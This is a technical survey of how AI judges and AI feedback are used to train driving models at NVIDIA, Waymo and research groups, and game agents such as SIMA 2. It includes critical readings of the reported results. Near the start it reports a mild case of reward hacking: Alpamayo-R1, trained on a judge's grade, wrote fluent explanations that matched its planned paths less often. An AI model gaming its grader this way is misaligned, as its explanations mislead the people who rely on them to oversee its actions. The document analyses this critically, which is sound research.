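| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Grade | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Grade and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Grade, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Training on the grade alone made the explanations more like the references and the driving slightly less like the recordings. The explanations also matched the planned paths less often. This is a mild case of reward hacking, because the model could raise its grade without planning a better path. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained this way can write fluent explanations that have little to do with its actions.

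The only sign that the judge alone improved driving is a fall in close encounters from 6.9% to 5.8%, reported without margins of error. The larger improvements came with the two rule-based rewards. Paths moved closer to the recordings when the researchers added the consistency reward, and close encounters fell sharply when they added the safety reward.

The judge may still have helped in combination with the rules. A consistency reward is more useful when the explanation describes the right manoeuvre, because otherwise it trains the car to follow a bad plan. A run with the consistency and safety rewards but no judge would settle this, but the comparison does not include one.

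The paper's abstract reports that RL improved reasoning quality by 45%, a rise from 3.1 to 4.5 in grades from the same judge that supplied the reward. Training a model to raise a judge's grades will usually raise them, whether or not people would find the model's explanations better. The researchers' two examples look like real progress. In one, the model trained by imitation missed construction barriers, while the version trained by RL identified them and explained that the car should move right. But the researchers chose these examples, and two clips cannot support a figure for the whole dataset.

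The team could have tested the driving model's explanations more independently by using the human evaluators or GPT-5's true-or-false evaluation, which it had already compared with human judgement when it checked the labels.

In the original abstract, Wang and colleagues stated that a large reasoning model had measured the 45% gain. When they revised the paper in January 2026, they kept the figure but dropped that statement from the abstract. The abstract's other figure, a 37% gain in consistency, is more reliable because it was measured with fixed rules. In the original version, both figures are for the model trained without the safety reward. With all three rewards, the gains were 42% and 34%.

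### What the whole system gained

Other results compare Alpamayo-R1 with a baseline that plans paths without writing explanations. On difficult recorded clips, the researchers measured the average distance between the recorded path and the best of six planned paths. This distance was 0.994 metres for the baseline and 0.868 metres for Alpamayo-R1, which the abstract reports as an improvement of up to 12%.

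The gain came from the labels, not the AI judge, because the researchers compared the models at the imitation stage, where the judge played no part. A third model, which learned to name simple manoeuvres before planning but not to give reasons, reached 0.928 metres. Software had derived these manoeuvres from the recorded motion using fixed rules. The manoeuvres therefore account for about half of the improvement, and the explanations, most of them written by AI, account for the rest.

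The closed-loop test used AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recordings. The first of the paper's two versions reported 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters with other road users in this test. The second, from January 2026, reports 35% fewer close encounters. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, the rate of close encounters fell from 17% to 11% in 75 scenarios, or from about 13 scenarios to 8. That is encouraging, but a difference of about five scenarios could well be due to chance.

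The test also had limits that could affect both models' results. As described in the original version, other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. The researchers excluded any incident that occurred after the car had moved more than four metres from its recorded path, because the reconstructed images become unreliable there. This rule may well exclude incidents in which the car went badly wrong.

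Wang and colleagues also drove a test vehicle with the model in city traffic and report that it handled complex situations, such as stopping at a red light and then turning, without human intervention. The test shows that the model can run fast enough to control a car, but it did not include a model trained without the AI judge for comparison.

### Alpamayo 2 Super: one model as teacher, labeller and critic

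NVIDIA's later Alpamayo models are meant to train other models. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the documentation for a model released in August 2026, reports that the model has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained it on about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million explanations. In one test it needed about 70 gigabytes of memory, more than the 64 gigabytes in the in-vehicle computer that NVIDIA recommends. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the series, accordingly describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in a data centre, from which developers can distil smaller models for the car.

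The model can contribute to a smaller model's training in three ways:

- **Teacher.** The student learns to reproduce Alpamayo's paths and explanations, or the numbers inside its network. Students of Roach learned from the same two kinds of signal in CARLA.
- **Labeller.** Alpamayo writes explanations for a company's own recordings, taking over the work that GPT-5 did for Alpamayo-R1. It can also draw boxes around the objects it mentions, so that a reviewer can check which pedestrian or car it means.
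- **Critic.** It plans its own path and explanation for a scene, and the developers compare the smaller model's output with them.

NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends all of these uses, but combining them can hide Alpamayo's errors. If Alpamayo tends to pass cyclists too closely, a student distilled from it will learn to do the same, and the student's path will closely match Alpamayo's when the two are compared. The critic would score down only a student that left more room. Developers can avoid this by testing the student against human drives or in a simulator that records collisions.

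Labelling can have a similar weakness. By default, the model receives the path the car went on to drive. If that path is missing, NVIDIA suggests having Alpamayo predict one and then explain it as though the car had driven it. A poor prediction would then enter the training data along with a plausible reason for it.

NVIDIA tested the labels by comparing them with expert annotations on 8,000 clips, using one of its own models as the judge. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.652 for similarity, and Qwen3-VL, a general model of about the same size, scored 0.450. NVIDIA gives the same two scores for a test of how well the models answer questions about a scene, so it may have described one test twice. Comparing the labels with expert annotations is a better check than having a model grade them without a reference, but NVIDIA does not report how often the judge's scores match human ratings.

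The larger model drives only a little better than its predecessor. The AlpaSim score rises with the distance a car covers between incidents.

| Model | Parameters | AlpaSim score | Distance from recorded path | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 (formerly Alpamayo-R1) | 10 billion | 0.73 | 1.22 m | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 0.916 m | 0.414 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 0.911 m | 0.433 |
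| GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | 0.502 |

The margins of error for Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super overlap in the closed-loop test. GPT-5.5, a general model, explained unfamiliar scenes better than any of the Alpamayo models. A company that mainly needs explanations as labels might therefore do better with a general model, and NVIDIA itself used GPT-5 for this purpose.

These scores are for the teacher model. NVIDIA's material on the release does not report driving results for a distilled student small enough to run in a car. In August 2026, the company expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of the year or in early 2027.

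NVIDIA has released AlpaGym, a system for RL training in AlpaSim. It again uses GRPO, but each attempt is now a closed-loop drive in which a learned traffic model makes other road users react. NVIDIA suggests rewards based on measured quantities, such as progress, collisions and comfort, and recommends starting with progress and a few penalties for serious failures. It does not suggest an AI judge, which makes sense for AlpaGym because a simulator can detect a collision without one.

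### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo has described its use of AI feedback in two company posts. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a system with three main parts. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator creates traffic situations for it, and the Critic evaluates how it drives.

All three start from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and allows quick reactions. Another part, a VLM that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, helps with unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire and the lane beside it is clear, the car would have room to pass, but the VLM can signal that it should turn around. A third part uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.

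Waymo adapts this network into three large teacher models, one each for driving, simulating and criticising. The Driver teacher is too large to run on the car's computer in real time, and the other two would cost too much to run over hundreds of millions of simulated miles. Waymo therefore distils each teacher into a smaller student model.

The Critic's large teacher model analyses examples of driving and produces judgements, from which a smaller student model learns. The student then searches driving logs for problems and gives feedback on the quality of the driving. As in Motif, the large model trains the small one, which does most of the judging.

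Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) that the Critic examines millions of miles of road driving each week and tens of billions in simulation. It looks for danger, breaches of traffic law, clumsy turns and uncomfortable braking. No team of people could review that much driving, so Waymo uses the Critic and its engineers concentrate on the hardest cases.

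### The inner and outer loops

Waymo uses the Critic in two learning loops. The inner loop is ordinary RL inside the Simulator, where the other traffic reacts to the Driver. The Driver can repeatedly practise situations such as another car cutting across three lanes of a freeway, without endangering anyone.

The outer loop begins on real roads:

1. The Critic flags a moment when a driverless car drove less well than it should have.
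2. Waymo generates better ways of handling that moment and adds them to the Driver's training data.
3. The retrained Driver faces tests in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
4. Waymo's safety process decides whether the new version may drive on public roads.

Step 2 resembles DAgger because the correction addresses a mistake the Driver itself made. Waymo says its driverless mileage now far exceeds the manual driving it once relied on, so an increasing share of its data comes from the Driver's own behaviour. This makes the Critic more important, because a bad habit it fails to flag stays in the data as an example of normal driving.

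Riders and local communities also report problems, which can help Waymo find some of the faults the Critic misses. They are more likely to notice a car that blocks a driveway than one that leaves slightly too little room for a cyclist.

### Who checks the Driver

Waymo writes in the August post that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate Critic reduces that risk because it has its own training and purpose, and because it works from logs, which show how a situation ended. A log can show, for example, that a truck had to brake hard when a car pulled out in front of it, whereas the car's driver could only guess beforehand whether the truck would slow down.

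But the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, as Waymo explained in December, so they may share its blind spots. If the foundation model tends to miss thin cables hanging across a street, the Driver might drive into one, the Simulator might leave them out of its version of the street, and the Critic might approve a drive that passed dangerously close to one. A correction could go through every automated step of the outer loop without anyone discovering the original fault. Separate training may remove some of these shared errors, but the posts include no measurement of how often the Driver and the Critic make the same ones.

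The foundation model's design offers a partial safeguard. Besides its internal numerical representations, the model outputs objects, their properties and a map of the road. Waymo uses these to give the Critic and the RL process verifiable feedback. For example, a rule can check the distance between two listed objects without relying on the Critic's judgment of the driving, but it can't check the distance to an object the model failed to list.

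A separate validation layer on board the car checks each path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it, and can block one that risks a collision. The Critic influences what the Driver learns over many drives. If it teaches the Driver the wrong thing, the validation layer can still block a dangerous path that results. The layer would probably do little about a Driver that had learned to hesitate too long at junctions, since waiting breaks no physical limit.

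Waymo calls this layer independent, although it too uses AI. The December post also says that the foundation model produces signals for validating paths. It is unclear how much the layer detects on its own, but if it depends on those signals to locate other road users, it could miss the same pedestrian that the Driver missed.

### What Waymo's safety record can show

Waymo reported more than 100 million driverless miles in December 2025 and more than 200 million in August 2026. In the December post, it claimed a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. No other system in this field of research offers this kind of evidence, which is based on injuries on real streets rather than a judge's scores.

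Waymo's record reflects the whole system. The cars have lidar, radar and cameras, they use detailed maps, and the validation layer can overrule the Driver. People also help decide when a new version is ready. Any of these could account for much of the difference, and a car with the same equipment might have a similar record if Waymo had trained it with simpler rewards and human reviewers.

Neither post reports a test of how much the Critic contributes, in which human reviewers compare Drivers trained with and without its feedback, not knowing which is which. Waymo could train both versions in the same Simulator, using only measured terms such as collisions and progress for the one without the Critic. Waymo also doesn't say how the Critic's judgements become rewards, how often they match those of human experts, or how many serious problems the Critic misses.

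## AI judges for driving models trained on recorded data, 2025 to 2026

Waymo can run a new version of its Driver in a simulator and then on real streets, but most research groups work from recordings. A recording shows only the path the human driver took through each scene. If a model in training proposes to pass a parked van where the human waited behind it, the recording doesn't show what would have happened. Imitation learning avoids this problem by treating any departure from the human path as an error. RL compares several paths through the same scene, so it needs some way to judge the paths that nobody drove.

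Researchers usually judge these driving models with NAVSIM's rule-based score, which requires a detailed map and the exact position of every road user. Ordinary dash-cam video doesn't include either. The score is also wrong in some unusual scenes, so several teams have tried AI judges instead.

### Where the rules go wrong

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, examined the score from version 2 of NAVSIM, called EPDMS:

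$$\text{EPDMS} = \prod_{m \in P} s_m \cdot \frac{\sum_{m \in Q} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in Q} w_m}$$

Each $s_m$ is a subscore between 0 and 1, and $w_m$ is its weight. EPDMS has the same structure as the original NAVSIM score but includes more measures. Group *P* covers collisions, the drivable area, the direction of travel and traffic lights. Group *Q* covers time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two measures of comfort.

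The lane-keeping score is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, whatever the reason. The progress score is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a rule-based planner would have covered. On NAVSIM's test scenes, trained human drivers average only 0.87 on each of these two measures and 0.90 overall. Song and colleagues looked through the low-scoring scenes and often found sensible driving, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle or slowing down out of caution. A path that stays in its lane behind the stopped vehicle often scores higher, so training on this score may teach a model to wait there.

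### IRL-VLA: a network that predicts the simulator's score

In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025), a team led by the car-parts maker Bosch, trained a reward model to predict NAVSIM's score from camera images and a proposed path. The model replaces the simulator during RL. This was meant to reduce the computation needed to apply the scoring rules, not to correct the rules' mistakes.

The reward model needs examples of bad driving as well as good, and human recordings contain few. The researchers obtained them in three ways:

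- Their driving model is a diffusion planner, which starts from a random path and refines it in steps. They kept the unfinished paths from every step.
- They grouped human paths into as many as 8,192 typical shapes and tried these shapes in other scenes.
- They started the car from several different positions in each scene.

The simulator scored all of these paths, and the reward model learned to predict eight of the nine part scores. The ninth, a comfort measure, needs two simulations per scene, so the researchers left it out. The training loss adds up the errors:

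$$L = \sum_i \sum_m w_m \left| \hat{r}_{i,m} - r_{i,m} \right|$$

Here $r_{i,m}$ is the simulator's score for path *i* on measure *m*, and $\hat{r}_{i,m}$ is the reward model's prediction.

The driving model learned first by imitation and then by RL with the predicted scores as rewards. The table shows its results on 136 difficult NAVSIM scenes. Higher numbers are better.

| Training | Collisions | Drivable area | Progress | Overall |
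|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.3 | 92.4 | 83.9 | 74.4 |
| Imitation, then RL | 96.9 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 74.9 |

After RL, the car covered much more ground but caused more collisions and left the road more often, and the overall score hardly moved. The researchers kept an imitation term in the loss during RL, and the result depended on its weight. A weight of 0.5 gave the 74.9, while weights of 1 and 0.1 gave 73.9 and 73.4, both lower than before RL. With so few scenes, a gain of half a point could easily be chance. The team's entry took second place in a 2025 challenge on NAVSIM with a score of 45.0, which isn't comparable with the 74.9 because the latter covers only the benchmark's real scenes, not its synthetic ones.

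Jiang and colleagues describe NAVSIM as a closed-loop test, but open-loop is the better label because the model plans only one path per scene.

The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *IRL-VLA* classes the method as RL from AI feedback. A network provides the reward, but its judgements are based on NAVSIM's rules, which the supplement acknowledges reflect human-designed heuristics rather than human preferences. The reward model can therefore reproduce the rules' mistakes about stopped vehicles and add its own errors. It also does not predict how a scene will change, so the policy still gets no practice in recovering from its errors. In some synthetic scenes that began with the car in the oncoming lane, none of the planned paths returned it to the correct lane.

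### VL-DPO: Gemini picks a path

A general VLM might supply common sense that the rules don't capture. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Waymo researchers, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge without further training.

Their driving model proposes 12 paths for a scene. Gemini receives five wide camera images taken a second apart, the car's speed, its route and an overhead drawing of each path. It answers a series of questions about the scene, the important objects, what they will do next and what could go wrong, then recommends a manoeuvre and picks one path. The researchers pair the chosen path with each of the 11 others and train the driving model on these pairs.

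They train it by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a reward model nor RL. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but takes the rewards from the driving model itself. A path's reward is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the path has become since training began. The loss for one pair is then

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

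where *w* is the chosen path and *l* the rejected one. The model in training gives a path the probability π, and a frozen copy of the original model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the original model gives the chosen path a probability of 10% and a rejected path 20%. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Training then raises the chosen path to 15% and lowers the rejected one to 10%. With β = 1, the two terms are log 1.5 = 0.41 and log 0.5 = −0.69. Their difference is 1.10, σ gives 0.75, and the loss falls to 0.29. With β = 0.1, the same change would lower the loss only to 0.64, leaving more room to reduce it by changing the probabilities further. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the original.

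The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. If the chosen path's probability fell from 10% to 8% and the rejected path's fell from 20% to 5%, the loss would be 0.27, slightly lower than in the first case, even though the model had become less likely to drive the path that Gemini preferred.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 479 scenes from a Waymo dataset in which people had scored three paths per scene, each from 0 to 10. The rater score in the table is the human score of the path that the model's plan resembles. The distance is the average gap over five seconds between the plan and the path people scored highest.

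| Training | Rater score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.20 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated human path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, with Gemini's manoeuvre as an extra target | 7.84 | 2.83 m |
| Imitation, with Gemini's manoeuvre as an input | 8.06 | 2.72 m |
| Imitation and pairs ranked by people | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

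The paper's headline gain of 11.94% compares the last row of its results table with the first. Almost two thirds of that gain came from imitating paths that people rated highly, which involves no AI feedback. Training on Gemini's pairs after imitation raised the resulting score by 4%. Without imitation, training on the pairs raised the score slightly and moved the plans further from the path people preferred.

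A coarse label such as "left lane change" did almost as well as the preference pairs and brought the plans closer to the preferred path. In practice, though, Gemini would have to supply the label while the car is driving, whereas DPO needs Gemini only during training.

Gemini's pairs also led to a higher rater score than human pairs, but this doesn't show that Gemini is the better judge. People had ranked only three paths per scene, which gives at most three pairs, compared with Gemini's 11, and the human pairs led to a smaller distance. Gemini's own choices had a rater score of 7.30, only slightly above the 7.23 for the original model's most likely path. Xu and colleagues argue that the rater score is too coarse to reflect most improvements in a single choice.

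All of these tests are open-loop, and the paper gives no margins of error. Their advantage over most tests of AI feedback in driving is that people supplied the ratings and Gemini played no part in the evaluation.

### ELF-VLA: when every attempt scores zero

GRPO, the algorithm used in Alpamayo-R1's RL stage, learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* that in some emergencies and difficult left turns, all of their model's attempts received a driving score of zero.

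Their version of GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If eight attempts all score 0, every numerator is 0, and the model can fail the same scene indefinitely without learning anything from it.

Luo and colleagues' system, ELF-VLA, adds a ninth attempt made with help:

1. A teacher model, Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, receives the scene, the failed path and the path the human drove.
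2. It writes a report on the choice of manoeuvre, the student's reasoning, and any failures of safety or efficiency. The report ends with a correction, such as to brake earlier or keep further left.
3. The student reads the report and tries again.
4. If the new path scores higher than all eight originals, it joins the group.

If the corrected path scores 0.9, the mean of the nine scores is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.28. The corrected path then has an advantage of +2.8 and each failure has −0.35, so the model can now learn from the group.

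The student must learn to produce the corrected path without the report, but it initially assigns that path a very low probability when the report is missing. Standard training might barely raise such small probabilities, so the researchers pass each probability *x* in the corrected answer through the function *x*/(*x* + 0.1). Raising a step's probability from 1% to 11% then adds 0.43 to the training objective, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.01.

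A bad report can do only limited damage, because NAVSIM's rules determine whether the teacher's explanation helped, and a report that leads to a worse path changes nothing. The teacher also sees the human's path when it writes the correction, so some of the benefit may come from passing on the human's answer in words rather than from the teacher's own understanding of driving.

*Reflect-VLA* (Luo, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that ELF-VLA scores 91.0 on NAVSIM's original test. AdaThinkDrive, an earlier model of the same size from some of the same researchers, scores 90.3. The two systems were developed separately, so comparing them can't show how much of the 0.7-point difference came from the teacher's reports.

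Reflect-VLA tests more closely whether a driving model learns more from explanations than from scores. It drops the separate teacher and turns NAVSIM's scoring results into a written diagnosis. A frozen copy of the model takes as input the diagnosis and the failed path of the student, the model being trained. The student then learns to match the copy's probabilities at each step of that path. As in DAgger, the labels cover the student's own mistakes. Reflect-VLA uses the driving score only to separate paths that need correcting from those the student should keep.

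| Parameters | RL on the driving score | Reflect-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| 2 billion | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| 4 billion | 91.2 | 91.5 |

The gains are under a point but appear at all three sizes, and Reflect-VLA needed less than a tenth of the training time. These NAVSIM results are open-loop, and the same rules produced both the diagnosis and the test scores.

### DriveReward: a small judge that reasons before it scores

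*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge designed to score a path without a map or object positions. The team, from Tsinghua University and Xiaomi, trained a VLM with one billion parameters, small enough to run throughout RL. The model receives the front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the proposed path. It writes out its reasoning and then gives seven scores, whereas VLM-RL's judge reduces the scene to one similarity score.

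The training set covers paths that people drove, paths borrowed from other recordings and paths proposed by planning software. Many of the borrowed and proposed paths are bad ones. The paper puts its size at 200,000 samples in one place and 300,000 in another. The labels have two sources:

- **Rules.** NAVSIM's simulator supplied five scores, including those for collisions and progress. A sixth checks whether the path ends roughly where the command required. Without it, a car that safely misses its exit can still get high marks.
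- **A larger model.** Qwen3.5, with 35 billion parameters, judged legality. A path gets 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. Qwen3.5 also wrote the reasoning for the small model to copy. To help it, the researchers drew the path on the image and marked the points where the car would hit something or leave the road.

Chen and colleagues tested the judge on 5,000 samples.

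| Judge | Collisions | Drivable area | Command | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 8 billion, untrained | 64.2% | 63.7% | 64.2% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion, untrained | 59.9% | 61.5% | 80.1% | 78.8% |
| DriveReward, 1 billion | 80.6% | 81.2% | 99.9% | 97.6% |

"Untrained" means without training on this task. The small specialist beat general models several times its size, but it was wrong about collisions in one case out of five. Its 97.6% for legality measures agreement with labels generated by Qwen3.5, not with human judgment or a traffic code. Violations are also rare in the data, so a judge that called everything legal would score well.

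The judge was much more accurate when it reasoned before scoring. When the researchers removed the written reasoning from the training data, accuracy on collisions fell to 71.3%, and the average error in the progress score rose from 0.23 to 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 1.

In open-loop tests on NAVSIM, RL with this judge raised an 8-billion-parameter driving model's score from 85.6 to 86.8. RL with the exact rules raised it to 87.9, so RL with the judge achieved about half the gain without needing a map. The pattern was much the same for a smaller model.

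The closed-loop test used Bench2Drive's simulated images, although the judge had learned only from real ones.

| Reward during RL | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Exact rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Exact rules with DriveReward's command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

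The judge again produced much of the improvement that the rules did, this time about three quarters, and adding two of its scores to the rules helped a little more. This is good evidence that the judge learned something general about driving. However, the driving models were weak compared with the best student of a rule-based teacher, which scores 95.2 on the same benchmark. RL also made every model's ride much less comfortable, and the model with the best score had the roughest ride. Comfort is only a small part of the reward, and almost every path in the judge's data had full marks for it.

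In another experiment, AdaThinkDrive proposed four paths per scene and DriveReward chose among them. DriveReward's choices raised the NAVSIM score from 90.3 to 90.5, with slightly more collisions, while perfect choices would have raised it to 93.0. DriveReward can evidently distinguish good driving from bad, but hardly from slightly better driving. That limits its use for training strong driving models, whose attempts at a scene will mostly be close in quality.

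### How often AI judges agree with people

DriveReward learned mostly from rules, so high accuracy on its own benchmark doesn't mean that people would agree with its judgments. Two projects involving NVIDIA compared AI judges directly with human opinion, both in open-loop tests.

Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs of paths for DriveCritic, choosing scenes where the rules were likely to be wrong. Each pair contains the human driver's path and an alternative from a fixed list. In some pairs, one path keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the rest, the paths differ only in progress. The paper's main author labelled the 1,166 test pairs alone. For training, the researchers assumed the human's path was better in the first kind of pair and had GPT-5 label the second kind. Given detailed instructions, GPT-5 had matched the author's labels on 82% of pairs of the second kind.

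The DriveCritic model, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, agreed with the author on 76.0% of the test pairs, against 41.4% for EPDMS. EPDMS did worse than chance only because the researchers had picked scenes that it misjudges. The author preferred the human's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so a judge that could recognise that path and always chose it would score 78%. The paper doesn't make this comparison. DriveCritic is not told which path is the human's, but much of its training rewarded picking it, so it may partly have learned what human paths look like.

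*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gathered many more human judgements and asked a simpler question. Annotators watched 10,732 segments of human driving that had scored badly under the rules and answered whether the driving was reasonable. The researchers cut these segments into 33,577 two-second windows, of which 15.3% showed unreasonable driving. The rules had thus flagged mostly acceptable driving, along with some real faults such as cutting a corner through the opposite lane.

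DriveJudge's VLM does not score the driving. It decides which of seven rules make sense in the scene, and ordinary software then applies those rules:

$$S = \prod_{m \in P}\left(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\right) \cdot \frac{\sum_{m \in Q} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in Q} g_m w_m}$$

The switch $g_m$ is 1 if rule *m* applies and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car crosses the centre line to pass a stopped truck, which breaks the rules on direction and lane keeping, but otherwise drives perfectly. With every rule on, the zero for direction makes the total score zero. If the VLM switches off those two rules, the total score is 1.

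The table compares the judges on pairs of drives and on single drives. Sun and colleagues removed the pairs without a clear winner from DriveCritic's test, leaving 862 pairs. The last column gives the chance that a reasonable drive gets a higher score than an unreasonable one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | All 1,166 pairs | 862 clearer pairs | Reasonable or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
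| GPT-5 (GPT-5.4 in the last column) | 55.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | – | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| Path closer to the human's | – | 70.5% | – |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% | – |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion | – | 82.8% | 78.9% |

The two EPDMS figures can't come from the same calculation, because they work out to about 483 correct answers among all the pairs but 487 among the 862 that remained. The two papers probably computed the scores or handled ties differently.

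General models did poorly without special training. GPT-5.4's answers matched the annotators on about 77% of the single drives, but a judge that called every drive reasonable would have matched them on 76.7%. VL-DPO relied on a general model without special training, though that model had to choose among 12 paths rather than spot a fault in one.

Rule-based judges penalize sensible exceptions to their rules, while VLMs are poor at geometry. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, DriveCritic's output wrongly stated that no vehicle blocked the road. Its answer also changed on 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths. Its input covers only a single moment, so it can misread a traffic light that is about to change.

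DriveJudge uses software for the geometry, so it again needs the maps and object positions that DriveReward was meant to do without. None of its seven rules covers traffic lights, so a car that ran a red light smoothly, without hitting anything, could get full marks, although the annotators marked such driving as unreasonable. The VLM can also switch off any rule, including the one for collisions. Its prompt includes the instruction that collisions always matter, but the formula doesn't enforce this.

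DriveJudge might make a better reward than EPDMS, but Sun and colleagues have not yet trained a driving model with it. Any advantage may be small on ordinary roads. When the team used each score to rank eight versions of leading driving models on NAVSIM's standard test, the rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent versions.

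## SIMA 2 and game agents that learn from Gemini's scores, 2025 to 2026

Unlike a driving model trained on recordings, a game-playing agent can try a plan and observe the result, but its training still requires a signal of whether the plan worked. NetHack prints messages about what the player has done, but most commercial games hide their internal state, and a program can detect only outcomes that leave a clear trace on the screen, such as a line of text. *SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, describes an agent that learns instead from the scores Gemini gives to videos of its play.

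### Learning from people first

SIMA 2 is a fine-tuned version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model the team chose for its speed. It receives the screen image and an instruction, and writes text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It gets no positions or other data from inside the game. Julian Togelius, a researcher at New York University, calls real-time play under these conditions "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

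Most of the training data came from people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments. In some sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so the recordings show which instruction led to which actions. Gemini Pro, a larger model, then added written reasoning and dialogue to a small selection of the recordings, much as GPT-5 wrote explanations for Alpamayo-R1. Finally, the team trained the agent with RL on tasks with outcomes that code could verify.

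In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1. Its success rate was also more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each of two games it had not trained on: Minecraft and ASKA, a 2024 game in which the player builds a Viking village. These tasks are hard for people who have never played the games, who completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks on their first attempts.

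Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Using Gemini as a judge therefore depends on the usual assumption that success is easier to recognise than to achieve.

### How the self-improvement loop works

Once SIMA 2 has learned from people, it can practise in a new game without further demonstrations:

1. One Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from there.
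2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A second Gemini model watches the video of the attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100. Its prompt contains a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The attempt and its score go into a store of experience, and the team trains the next version of the agent on this store.
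5. The new version plays, and the task setter can use its scores to choose more of the tasks it does badly.

Earlier, ELLM used a language model to propose goals, and Baumli and colleagues used CLIP to reward an agent for reaching goals. SIMA 2 combines the two ideas in games with far more complex visuals.

The team does not explain how it uses the scores in training, and the method affects how much harm a wrong score can do. If the agent learns by copying attempts that score well, a good attempt with a low score is only a wasted example. If the team uses RL, the same mistake could teach the agent to avoid something it did well.

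### Calibrating the scores

People watched pairs of recorded attempts at the same task and chose the better one. The researchers then adjusted the rubric in Gemini's prompt until its scores agreed with these choices on a small set of recordings. For example, if people preferred the first of two attempts to pick up sticks, but Gemini gave it 40 points and the second one 55, the researchers would reword the rubric and score the pair again. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on human choices, whereas here only the wording of the prompt changes.

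Preference pairs can show whether Gemini ranks attempts correctly, but not whether 50 is the right threshold for success. If a new prompt added 20 points to every score, the order within each pair would stay the same, but an attempt that had scored 35 would count as a success. The team also collected people's yes-or-no ratings of success, which could be used to test the threshold. The team does not report how often Gemini agreed with people on either kind of judgement.

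### A fixed set of tasks in ASKA

In the first experiment, the researchers left out the task setter to see whether the agent improved at a fixed set of tasks. These included gathering berries, extinguishing a campfire, walking to a food silo and opening a workshop's menu. For comparison, the researchers recorded people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

SIMA 2 initially scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them. Its average was higher than that of the experienced players, but it exceeded the human score on only some of the tasks.

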